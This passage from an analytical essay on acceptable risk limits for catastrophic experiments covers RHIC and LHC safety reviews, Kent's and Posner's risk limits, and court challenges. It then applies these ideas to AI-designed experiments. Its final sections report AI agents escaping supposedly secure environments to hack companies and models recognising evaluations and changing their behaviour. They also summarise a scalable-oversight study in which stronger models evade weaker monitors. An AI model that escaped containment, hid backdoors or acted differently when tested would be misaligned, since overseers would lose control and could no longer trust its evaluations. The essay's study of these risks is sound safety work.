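Kent's stricter limits start from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site to stay below 10⁻⁵, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. These limits protected the people most at risk, typically between a few and a few hundred. Kent takes an accident that kills about five people as typical, so the lower figure allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that kills 6 billion, the equivalent probability is

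(5 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

The Board's rule does not strictly imply this, because it limits the risk to each exposed person. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction exposes each person to the same risk, so someone could argue that it meets the rule, although it would mean 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's decision to count total deaths goes beyond the rule, but it seems right when everybody is exposed.

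Future generations lower the limit again. If about 10¹⁰ people live on the Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

(10¹⁰ × 10⁹) ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷

That is about ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent points out that the Board's own guidelines give future people at least as much protection as people today. But those guidelines concern people who will exist and might be harmed, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing at all. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears that loss. He suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks it would not be far worse has little reason to set the limit below 10⁻¹⁵.

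### Objections to such strict limits

Kent accepts in part the objection that he counts the possible harm from RHIC but ignores the benefits of the research. RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, so a full accounting might justify a looser limit, though RHIC might also lead to an unforeseen harm. But the comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people who know what RHIC offers would still refuse to accept those deaths. And while benefits can make a risk worth taking, they cannot make it negligible, as RHIC's defenders had said it was.

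Some people objected to Kent that individuals do not live to minimise risk. Many take up dangerous sports, for example, so perhaps humanity should be equally relaxed about its own survival. Kent replies that policymakers count lives because people seem to value life more widely and more strongly than most other things. He could have added that climbers choose to take their risk, whereas most of the people a collider might kill have never heard of it.

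Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven supported the "asteroid test", and Kent cites a Brookhaven memo from February 2000 that discusses it. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, which puts the natural risk of extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the test, any artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ is acceptable.

Kent finds this irrational. Everyone alive will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally. The asteroid risk is also not simply a fact of life, since people can look for dangerous asteroids and try to deflect them. He admits, though, that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

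The next table converts each limit to a total for RHIC's planned ten years and compares it with three of the bounds from nature. It includes the illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for the LHC.

| Limit | Over ten years | Moon, iron at AGS energy (2 × 10⁻¹¹) | Supernovae (2 × 10⁻⁸) | Moon, iron at RHIC energy (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Meets | Meets | Fails |
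| 1,000 expected deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁸ | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| One expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Radiation rules | 10⁻¹⁴ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Radiation rules and future lives | 10⁻²¹ | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The supernova bound fails even the lenient asteroid test, though only by a factor of two. Someone who wanted RHIC to pass could choose a looser limit as easily as a more favourable bound. This is a strong reason to follow Kent's advice and agree on the limit before anyone does the calculation.

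The most practical objection is that risk limits like 10⁻¹⁵ would stop research altogether. Kent calls this defeatism. He thinks more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have tightened RHIC's bounds considerably. He would reconsider the policy if it proved unworkable, but he accepts that some interesting experiments might have to be postponed or abandoned.

His answer is reasonable for limits near one expected death but too optimistic for the strictest ones. RHIC's production estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ meets every limit in the table if the argument for it is sound. But if that argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, meeting the radiation limit requires the risk to be below 10⁻¹¹ even if the argument is wrong. Reviewers could support that claim only with another argument, which might also be wrong. Anyone who insists on a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year will therefore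 have to either rely on physicists' judgement at some point or refuse nearly every experiment for which somebody has described a way it could cause extinction.

### Posner's price for human extinction

Richard Posner tried to include the benefits by putting everything in dollars. According to *The Black Hole Case*, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and stressed that this was "*very* conservatively" estimated. That is $100,000 for each of 6 billion people, while American regulators usually value a life at several million dollars.

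Kapusta reports that Posner used a bound of 1 in 5 million a year, which matches the revised bound for "gold" hitting iron on the Moon. At that probability, the risk from RHIC would cost society up to $120 million a year. Posner doubted that the research was worth it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes him asking how such work benefits society as a whole and concluding that, without a good answer, even a slight risk of catastrophe was "a compelling argument against its continued subsidization". The government kept funding RHIC, and RHIC's programme grew.

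The result depends almost entirely on the probability. With the revised bounds from the Moon, the price of the risk over ten years ranges from $12,000 to $6 billion. For the LHC, *The Black Hole Case* runs the same calculation using Giddings and Mangano's conclusion that there is no significant risk, and the price is zero. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that risk-benefit analysis is "only useful if the risk is non-zero" and that the strangelet risk was too close to zero for it to help. That is true if the physics is right, but a reviewer most needs to put a price on the chance that the physics is wrong, and nobody has measured that chance.

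People's choices are also little help in setting a price. Posner observed that most people would want a fortune to play Russian roulette but nothing to accept a minuscule risk, because they cannot grasp such a small probability and so ignore it. He did not conclude that they place no value on their lives.

Parson found Posner's framework thinly developed and unevenly applied, and thought the book's recommendations rested instead on separate arguments about each danger. That criticism seems fair for RHIC. Posner's question about what the public gets from the research is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the $600 trillion figure.

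### Häggström on risking everything

The same dispute has arisen over advanced AI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks what chance of human extinction would be acceptable when a company releases a new model. He starts with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse, but nobody can demand zero risk. Häggström would not object to a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is lower than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street.

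For risks between these extremes, Häggström is less willing than Kent to decide by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. A one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Yet he will not declare the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Counting future people makes the problem worse. Some estimates of how many there could be, if humanity spreads through space, are so high that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk would mean trillions of expected deaths, and this reasoning would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström now considers the appeal to distant generations unnecessary, since the people alive today are reason enough for caution.

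A limit based on people now alive is sensible for experiments too. It is already strict, and it does not depend on guesses about the next billion years. Reviewers must still multiply a small probability by billions of lives, but they avoid the astronomical totals that make this method hardest to trust.

Häggström contrasts his caution with the view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed that everyone state a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2%, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats. That is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit, and for 8 billion people it means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk from AI, which he puts at tens of percent. He thinks developers should have to show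 that the risk is small before they release anything.

He also warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A limit therefore has to specify whether it covers a single run, a machine's lifetime or a whole field of research.

Even a low limit on risk leaves open whether the people exposed to it have consented. In medicine a patient can refuse a risky treatment, but if everyone on Earth could veto an engineering project, no large project would go ahead. Häggström concludes that individual consent cannot work for such projects and that the public should decide collectively, through elections in which voters understand the risk and candidates make it a central issue.

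## Choosing the reviewers and deciding who can stop an experiment

In each of the physics cases, the organisation that wanted to run the experiment chose the people who judged whether it was safe. The public did not vote on RHIC or the LHC.

### The reviewers and their ties

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their 1946 report for the laboratory that had built the atomic bomb. If they had found that the air could burn, Teller's campaign for a hydrogen bomb would have ended.

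For the RHIC review, Marburger appointed Jaffe, who ran MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics, as chair. Busza, also at MIT, led the team behind PHOBOS, one of RHIC's first four detectors, so a delay would have held up his own experiment. Sandweiss, at Yale, had helped lead E864, the strangelet search at the AGS, which tied him to Brookhaven but also meant that he knew the data behind the production estimate.

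Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who assessed RHIC separately, worked at CERN. *The Black Hole Case* says that CERN had heavy-ion collisions of its own to defend. Yet the three physicists reached two conclusions that did not help CERN. They exposed the weakness in the Moon argument and warned that their own bound was too loose for the LHC.

The first version of the 2008 LHC review listed all five members under CERN's Theory Division. A revised version that September dropped Igor Tkachev's CERN affiliation. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but CERN had granted him a visiting post in 2006, and he held it in 2009.

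The president of CERN's Council then asked the CERN Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. Its panel included Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate from Utrecht, and two other theorists, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. The other two members had closer ties to the LHC, as Peter Braun-Munzinger worked on ALICE, its heavy-ion detector, and Matteo Cavalli-Sforza worked on ATLAS.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Ties to the project | Time taken |
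|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | The weapons laboratory | All three worked on nuclear weapons | Unknown |
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | One led a RHIC experiment | Under three months |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's director-general | One of six worked at CERN | At least six months |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | At least four of five worked in CERN's Theory Division | Under a year and a half |
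| Policy committee, 2008 | CERN's Council, through its standing committee | Two of five worked on LHC detectors | Under two months |

The wording grew stronger as the LHC analysis moved up through CERN. Johnson, a law professor, sums up the change in *The Black Hole Case* as going from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group, which included Mangano, wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger". The policy committee called the result a "proof" and wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger.

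He is right about the wording but too hard on the committee for citing the Sun as evidence. Giddings and Mangano relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, as he says, but they used the Sun too, to rule out danger from charged black holes. The committee also noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

### Candour and public relations

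Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, describes from the inside how physicists discussed RHIC. He is a theoretical physicist in Rome who accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament organisation. He trusted the experts' conclusion and was not seriously worried about RHIC, but it disturbed him that most of the colleagues he spoke to seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Some joked the matter away. The same people insisted that biologists who manipulate genes need outside oversight, because they considered the dangers in biology real.

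Calogero also criticised the journal *Nature*. It rejected the paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz as not interesting enough for its readers, then ran a reassuring commentary on the subject a week before the paper appeared elsewhere. He thought this looked like an attempt to manage public opinion.

The physicists had reason to be nervous, because the US Congress had abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant machine in Texas, after construction began. *The Black Hole Case* quotes Mangano telling an Oxford conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". The remark shows that one of the main reviewers believed the laboratory's survival was at stake, though it doesn't show that his analysis was biased.

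Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk first. Researchers would then find out, well before the experiment, whether they could guarantee that the risk stayed within that limit, and experts with no stake in the experiment would take part in the debate. Otherwise, he argued, the limit depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory consults. The public may then reasonably suspect that the review exists to support a decision already made.

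Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compared the 1946 report with the RHIC review in his essay "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review" (dated 19 June 2008 in *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*). He considered the first a genuine discussion of risk and the second an exercise in public relations. The 1946 report acknowledged that its writers might have missed something. Yudkowsky thought modern physicists could not do the same, because admitting "a single particle of uncertain danger" would threaten their funding. He concluded that an honest assessment now requires a classified project and a report written only for scientists and withheld from the public for fifty years.

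Secrecy may not explain the contrast in tone. The 1946 report was written after the Trinity test, for a military programme that was going to get its money anyway, so candour carried little risk. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the report's calculation for decades. Even after its release, the report was hard to get for a while. Kent found in 2003 that Los Alamos had withdrawn online access, probably because of security worries after September 2001. Kent was able to find the faults in the RHIC review because it was public.

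Calogero reached the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. He argued that muting discussion makes silly mistakes more likely, citing military research on the effects of radiation, where secrecy had suppressed debate. The history of the RHIC review supports him. Yudkowsky seems right about the pressure on scientists, but his remedy would remove open debate, the one safeguard that demonstrably worked.

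### Why the specialists still have to do it

Physicists can reasonably object to demands for reviewers with no stake in an experiment, since hardly anyone else can follow the safety argument. John Ellis, a member of the 2008 safety group, doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields would understand the paper by Giddings and Mangano. Calogero agreed that only experts can assess such risks reliably.

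Independent experts are also scarce. According to *The Black Hole Case*, nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. About 1,000 scientists from 19 countries were preparing to work at RHIC, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Even Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the paper that criticises its physicists, so a rule excluding everyone with ties to the laboratory would have excluded the most useful critic.

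The reviewers' main conclusions have also held up. Critics found errors, some of them embarrassing, but nobody has used one to show a credible way an experiment could cause a disaster. This is a reason to trust the specialists on the physics, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. The RHIC committee went wrong on that question, and physicists have no special authority to answer it.

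### The court cases

Opponents of the LHC asked courts in several countries to stop it.

| Case | Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss suit against CERN, 2008 | Dismissed | CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity |
| European Court of Human Rights, complaint against Austria | Request for an emergency halt refused, 29 August 2008 | None given; the court replied in a short e-mail |
| *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, federal court in Hawaii | Dismissed, 26 September 2008 | The US role in the LHC was too small for American environmental law to apply |
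| Appeal in *Sancho*, Ninth Circuit | Dismissal upheld, 24 August 2010 | The US government did not control CERN, so its conduct could not have caused the feared harm |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | Complaint refused, 18 February 2010 | The complainant had given no coherent account of how the harm would happen |

Sancho and Wagner relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before taking them. A victory would only have forced a pause while officials wrote the study. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but suggested that it belonged in politics. By the time she ruled, the LHC had already broken down because of a faulty electrical connection.

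The German complainant wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. The constitutional court held that she could not rely merely on the size of the feared disaster or on a general distrust of established physics. Otherwise, anyone could block any research by imagining a terrible enough outcome. This ruling is the most useful of these to a reviewer because it sets a minimum standard for raising a concern.

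None of the courts decided whether the LHC was safe. CERN's treaties oblige it to provide arbitration or a similar process for private disputes, but *The Black Hole Case* identified no plaintiff who had tried this as of late 2009. CERN would have controlled the form of the arbitration, so it might not have helped the plaintiffs.

### Judging the process instead of the physics

Johnson wanted courts to be able to do more. American judges can order a temporary halt if a case raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. The end of the world would be a greater hardship than any delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have as little as ten days to prepare for the hearing.

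The usual tools for deciding whether to stop an experiment do not help much. Judges screen expert evidence partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory, but here the test is the experiment itself. They also ask whether specialists accept the theory, which Johnson thinks proves little when the specialists want the machine to run. He overstates this, since astronomers who study white dwarfs gain nothing from a collider. Cost-benefit analysis is too sensitive to its assumptions. Posner had assumed a 1 in 10 million annual risk of disaster and calculated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million. When Johnson raised the guessed research benefit from $250 million to $350 million a year and cut the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion.

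He therefore proposed that judges examine how likely the scientists are to be wrong, under four headings:

1. **Theory.** A judge can see how new the underlying theory is and how often it has changed. CERN's 2003 review relied on black holes evaporating, and a year later Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real ones do, although Unruh told *The New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point.
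2. **Workmanship.** Long arguments and thin data leave more room for mistakes. For five of the eight white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano cite a single paper as their source for the observations.
3. **Group psychology.** People who have spent years on a machine may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that struck the shuttle.
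4. **Self-interest.** Careers and funding may depend on a particular answer. Plaintiffs can use a court's powers to obtain internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

Johnson took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC. He thought a disaster was unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a proper hearing. He found support in a 1946 case about a coal mine that threatened to cause landslides onto a railway, in which the appeal judges wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

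Johnson's four headings are a sensible way for an outsider to judge how far to trust a safety argument. They are much less useful for judging how dangerous an experiment is. Almost every large project has loyal staff, a deadline and money at stake, so a court that halted experiments on those grounds alone would halt nearly all of them. In the formula for argument failure, Johnson's method helps to estimate the chance that the argument is unsound, but not the chance of catastrophe if it is. The German standard fills part of this gap. A court or regulator could first require a coherent mechanism for the feared harm, then use Johnson's questions to decide how closely to examine the laboratory's answer.

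### Working rules

Anyone who can describe a mechanism and connect it to the experiment should be able to raise a concern. Outsiders such as Wagner and Bridgman asked reasonable questions without being specialists. The laboratory should answer in writing. CERN did this for Rössler by asking Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to examine his argument, but it put the reply on a website about its environmental record. Insiders who raise concerns also need some protection. According to a story that circulated with Yudkowsky's essay, Wilczek had to join the RHIC committee "to pay the wages of his sin" after mentioning strangelets in print.

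The body that authorises an experiment should choose and pay at least some of the reviewers. Calogero understood that nuclear power stations are already reviewed in roughly this way, with the builder organising the assessment and the licensing authority organising the devil's advocates. He also thought it odd to spend less than a few percent of an experiment's budget on studying its dangers. For a $500 million machine, 2% would be $10 million, enough to pay several dozen physicists for a year. Reviewers should start before construction, because a finished machine is very hard to cancel. They can rarely be completely independent, so they should declare their ties, and some should come from neighbouring fields.

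The laboratory should publish the full analysis, including any disagreements, early enough for outsiders to work through it. CERN kept the paper by Giddings and Mangano from the public until the policy committee had approved it, which left critics less than three months before the first beam. Any summary should keep the original wording of the conclusion, so that the people who decide are not told "impossible" when the analysis found "no significant risk".

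A case should be reopened if the review contains a serious error, if new theory or data removes one of its assumptions, or if a change to the experiment takes it outside the limits the reviewers considered. All three happened at RHIC or the LHC. The people who authorised the experiment should see the revised argument, which apparently did not happen at RHIC.

Somebody outside the laboratory must also be able to order a halt. At CERN, that power belongs to the Council, where each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions. The United States was only an observer, and most countries had no say. Calogero listed the President, Congress and the courts as those who could stop RHIC, and asked whether it was fair that the rest of the world had no say. Courts have no rule to enforce because no international agency sets safety standards for accelerators.

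Formal independence may not be enough either. Calogero recalls a French committee on major risks that could choose its own subjects and publish without permission. Soon after it began studying a planned high-speed railway that would pass close to a nuclear power station, the government abolished the committee with one line in a budget bill.

A project can survive a halt. The electrical fault in September 2008 delayed the LHC's first collisions by more than a year, but the machine recovered. Pausing a few months for a safety review would have caused a much shorter delay.

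These rules all depend on there being a large, publicly owned machine that somebody has to fund and approve. Calogero expected projects of that size to receive careful oversight almost automatically. He was more worried about fields such as genetic engineering, where a few people with modest equipment might cause a catastrophe and no council has to vote before they begin.

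## Which AI-designed experiments the physics arguments can cover

Researchers in the fields that worried Calogero, such as genetic engineering, would also have weaker safety arguments than the physicists had. Collider reviewers could bound a risk because their subject had several helpful features. An AI-designed experiment may have all of these features or hardly any.

### What made the physics cases tractable

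The physicists had well-tested theory, including conservation laws, which limit what a process can do whatever its mechanism. For example, air cannot keep burning if it loses energy faster than it gains it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that compares the fear of burning air with the fear of runaway AI, attributes the physicists' confidence to nuclear laws that were "straightforward and fairly well understood".

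Physicists knew the laws but not every reaction. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, contrasts the 1946 calculation with Castle Bravo, whose designers overlooked how lithium-7 would react, and is glad that the mistake was about lithium and not nitrogen. The difference was partly luck, but the 1946 conclusion also held even with an exaggerated fusion rate, whereas the bomb's designers needed the right yield.

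Reviewers also had few mechanisms of harm to assess. For the LHC there were four, and specialists could write down the physics of each. Higher-energy collisions of the same kind had already been happening in nature for billions of years.

Finally, the hazard could not adapt. Nitrogen nuclei react the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so the Oak Ridge measurements are as valid now as in the 1950s. The cosmic-ray bound n/N also depends on this, because it assumes every collision has the same chance of starting a disaster.

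### A physics instrument

AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors pass easily. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, list the limits they set for their search program, Urania. No light path could be longer than 4 kilometres, no suspended mass could exceed 200 kilograms, and no optical element was supposed to reflect more than 3.5 megawatts. Light takes about 27 millionths of a second to travel 4 kilometres and back, so two mirrors with light bouncing between them at the power limit would store

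(3.5 × 10⁶ watts) × (2.67 × 10⁻⁵ seconds) ≈ 93 joules

The laser light in the experiment carries less energy than a fast baseball pitch. Each particle of light carries only about one electronvolt, and hot stars have been producing more intense light of the same kind for billions of years. Reviewers can therefore argue for safety from both the low energy and the natural record. Nobody has suggested a mechanism for disaster, so there is no chain of steps to examine. The lasers could still blind somebody, but ordinary laboratory rules cover that risk.

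A reviewer can accept this argument without understanding the design, because the bound of 93 joules comes from the limits alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Adhikari's team needed months to work out why one layout included an extra three-kilometre ring for the light. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

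Someone still has to check those limits. Urania could not choose a longer path or a heavier mirror than the rules allowed, but it only lowered a design's score for excess laser power, so a design could still exceed that limit. The researchers also chose the limits themselves. At first they set none, and the software could propose detectors hundreds of kilometres across.

Newer programs make more of the design decisions. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) let machine learning choose the length and orientation of simulated detectors as well as their internal settings, within physical and geographical constraints. At least one AI-designed physics experiment has been built. Quanta Magazine reports that in December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built a design for linking the quantum states of particles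 that had never interacted, and it worked.

Some physics instruments would not pass a safety review as easily. If an AI system proposed a 100 TeV collider, the black hole argument would have the same gap as it does for the 100 TeV colliders people have already proposed.

### A new material or chemical

Chemists can use an energy argument to assess the risk of fires and explosions. A chemical reaction typically releases a few electronvolts per molecule, compared with 17.7 million electronvolts for the nitrogen reaction studied in 1946. Engineers already apply the same test on a smaller scale when they compare the heat a reaction produces with the heat its container can lose. The work of Robin, the FutureHouse system that looked for treatments for blindness in 2025, posed no serious risk of fire or explosion.

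Energy is a poor guide to whether a substance is poisonous or will slowly damage the environment. Nielsen's examples are asbestos, DDT, leaded gasoline and CFCs, all of which their inventors meant to be useful. CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, do not burn and hardly react with anything at ground level. But sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks them apart, and each chlorine atom released can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. An energy balance for the flask would not reveal this, because the Sun supplies the energy.

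A better argument identifies the steps necessary for harm and checks whether each could happen. To do widespread harm, a substance has to escape in large enough quantities, last long enough to spread, and then damage something. A laboratory sample is usually too small to meet the first condition. For example, a few grams of CFCs could not measurably thin the ozone layer, and the damage came only after industry had released millions of tonnes.

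Making only a small amount of a substance gives no protection if it can turn other material into more of itself, as a strangelet might. A mild form of this happened in ordinary chemistry in 1998, when a more stable crystal form of the HIV drug ritonavir appeared during manufacturing and traces of it made the original form very hard to produce. The conversion could not spread beyond ritonavir because it needs that molecule as raw material. A reviewer would want a similar argument about what limits any other substance that copies itself.

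A molecule that has never occurred in nature may have no natural record. Similar molecules provide some evidence, but a small change in structure can make a harmless compound toxic, and no theory predicts this nearly as reliably as nuclear physics predicts its own phenomena.

### An altered organism

An energy balance is almost no help in assessing the risk from an organism, which takes its energy from its surroundings and can multiply from a tiny sample. The closest equivalent to the 1946 safety factor is the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

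But nobody can yet calculate a microbe's reproduction number reliably from its genome, and evolution can change it. Suppose an escaped microbe has a reproduction number of 0.9. The outbreak will then average about ten cases before it ends. If each case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a variant that spreads, a single escape has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, even though the original microbe could not have caused an epidemic itself.

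Evolution has tried an enormous number of variants, so the natural record gives some evidence about small changes to existing organisms. That record is incomplete because a designer can combine changes that would be very unlikely to arise together. A more serious problem is that the history of infectious disease includes plagues, whereas the cosmic-ray argument works because no known collision has ever destroyed a star or a planet.

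The remaining argument depends on containment. The organism would have to escape, survive outside, spread and cause harm, and a laboratory can test some of these steps. The safeguards in AI design tools are less dependable. Nielsen's example is the Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025), a model trained on DNA from about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model does very badly when asked to generate viruses that infect people. Nielsen is nearly certain that further training could undo this safeguard, and the developers advise caution about such training. Because they released the model openly, a reviewer cannot assume the safeguard is still in place. It is uncertain how soon such tools will design whole viruses, and Nielsen found that biologists disagree sharply about it.

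### An experiment on AI systems

AI systems now design experiments on other AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the agents as nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and started from deliberately vague directions. On a scale from 0, where the student does no better than its teacher, to 1, where the student reaches its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 in a week. The agents scored 0.97 in five more days, but the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's headline. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers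 mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models on its own to reduce faults such as deception.

The electricity supply limits how much computing such an experiment can do, but not how much harm a computation can cause. It is more useful to check each step that would lead to harm. A dangerous model would have to be capable of serious harm, act on that capability, escape its test environment and resist attempts to stop it. The student models were very small by current standards, so they can probably be ruled out at the first step. But the agents running the experiment were far more capable, so a review would need to focus on them.

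Containment is hard to rely on. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A model that is good at hacking is both more likely to get out and harder to shut down, so these steps are not independent.

AI has no natural record comparable to that of cosmic rays striking Earth, and its own short history is of limited help because past systems were mostly weaker than new ones. The cosmic-ray argument for the LHC's safety would be similarly limited if every cosmic ray had less energy than the LHC's protons.

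An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, reports that some leading models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its results as reliable evidence about the model's real aims. The survey also notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A collider review needs an upper bound, which this kind of testing cannot provide.

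| Type of experiment | Energy balance | Chain of necessary steps | Natural record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics instrument | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes | Little, unless the design reaches new energies |
| Material or chemical | For fire and explosion only | Yes, mainly through quantity | For close relatives only | A reliable theory of toxicity and long-term effects |
| Altered organism | No | Partly, through containment | Partial, and it includes disasters | A way to predict spread from a genome and to allow for evolution |
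| AI system | No | Yes for weak models, doubtful for strong ones | None | A tested theory of behaviour, a full list of mechanisms and tests that models cannot recognise |

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2005 paper on doomsday catastrophes with Bostrom, has tried to apply the physicists' approach directly to AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports his claim that calculations like Compton's gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system, before they build one.

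The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students at MIT. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The paper models this as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. (The paper prints Compton's three in a million as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high.)

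Language models of different abilities played four such games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge who doesn't have the source text decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a flaw hidden in a program. Wargames has a military setting.

The paper rates the players with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. If the Houdini's score in a game is Δ points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

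1 ÷ (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

For each game, the researchers fitted lines relating a model's score in that game to its general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then considered a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the Guard for the next. Every link has to hold, so they multiplied the links' probabilities of success and looked for the number of links that gave the highest overall probability.

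For a system 400 points above the first Guard, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The paper's main text gives no single probability of losing control across the games, but Tegmark's 90% matches the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames.

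Much of that figure follows from the choice of a 400-point gap. The paper proves that a single link is the best arrangement if a game favours neither side and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's score. The Guard's chance is then 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%, so the assumptions alone give a failure rate of 91%, without any data from games. The rate would be 76% with a gap of 200 points and 99% with a gap of 800, and nobody knows how far a superintelligent system would be ahead of its supervisors.

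The model also assumes that the fitted lines continue for much stronger systems and that the links in the chain fail independently. The paper concedes that real links may depend on each other, which could lessen or worsen the errors. The Houdinis tried to deceive the Guards because the researchers prompted them to, while a real system might not try, or might be much better at it.

The result is therefore an estimate of the risk, whereas the physicists calculated bounds on it. The simplifications in the oversight model, unlike those in the 1946 calculation, can push the answer in either direction, so the true probability could be above or below 90%. There is also no natural evidence, comparable to the survival of white dwarfs, to check the estimate against. People can change the probability by inventing better supervision, but they cannot change how often nitrogen nuclei react.

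*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* is more modest than the headline. It describes its games as simplified and leaves the constant for future work in more realistic settings. It also has a useful formula for repeated risks. If control has a probability p of failing each time a supervision chain runs, and τ is the time between runs, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p)

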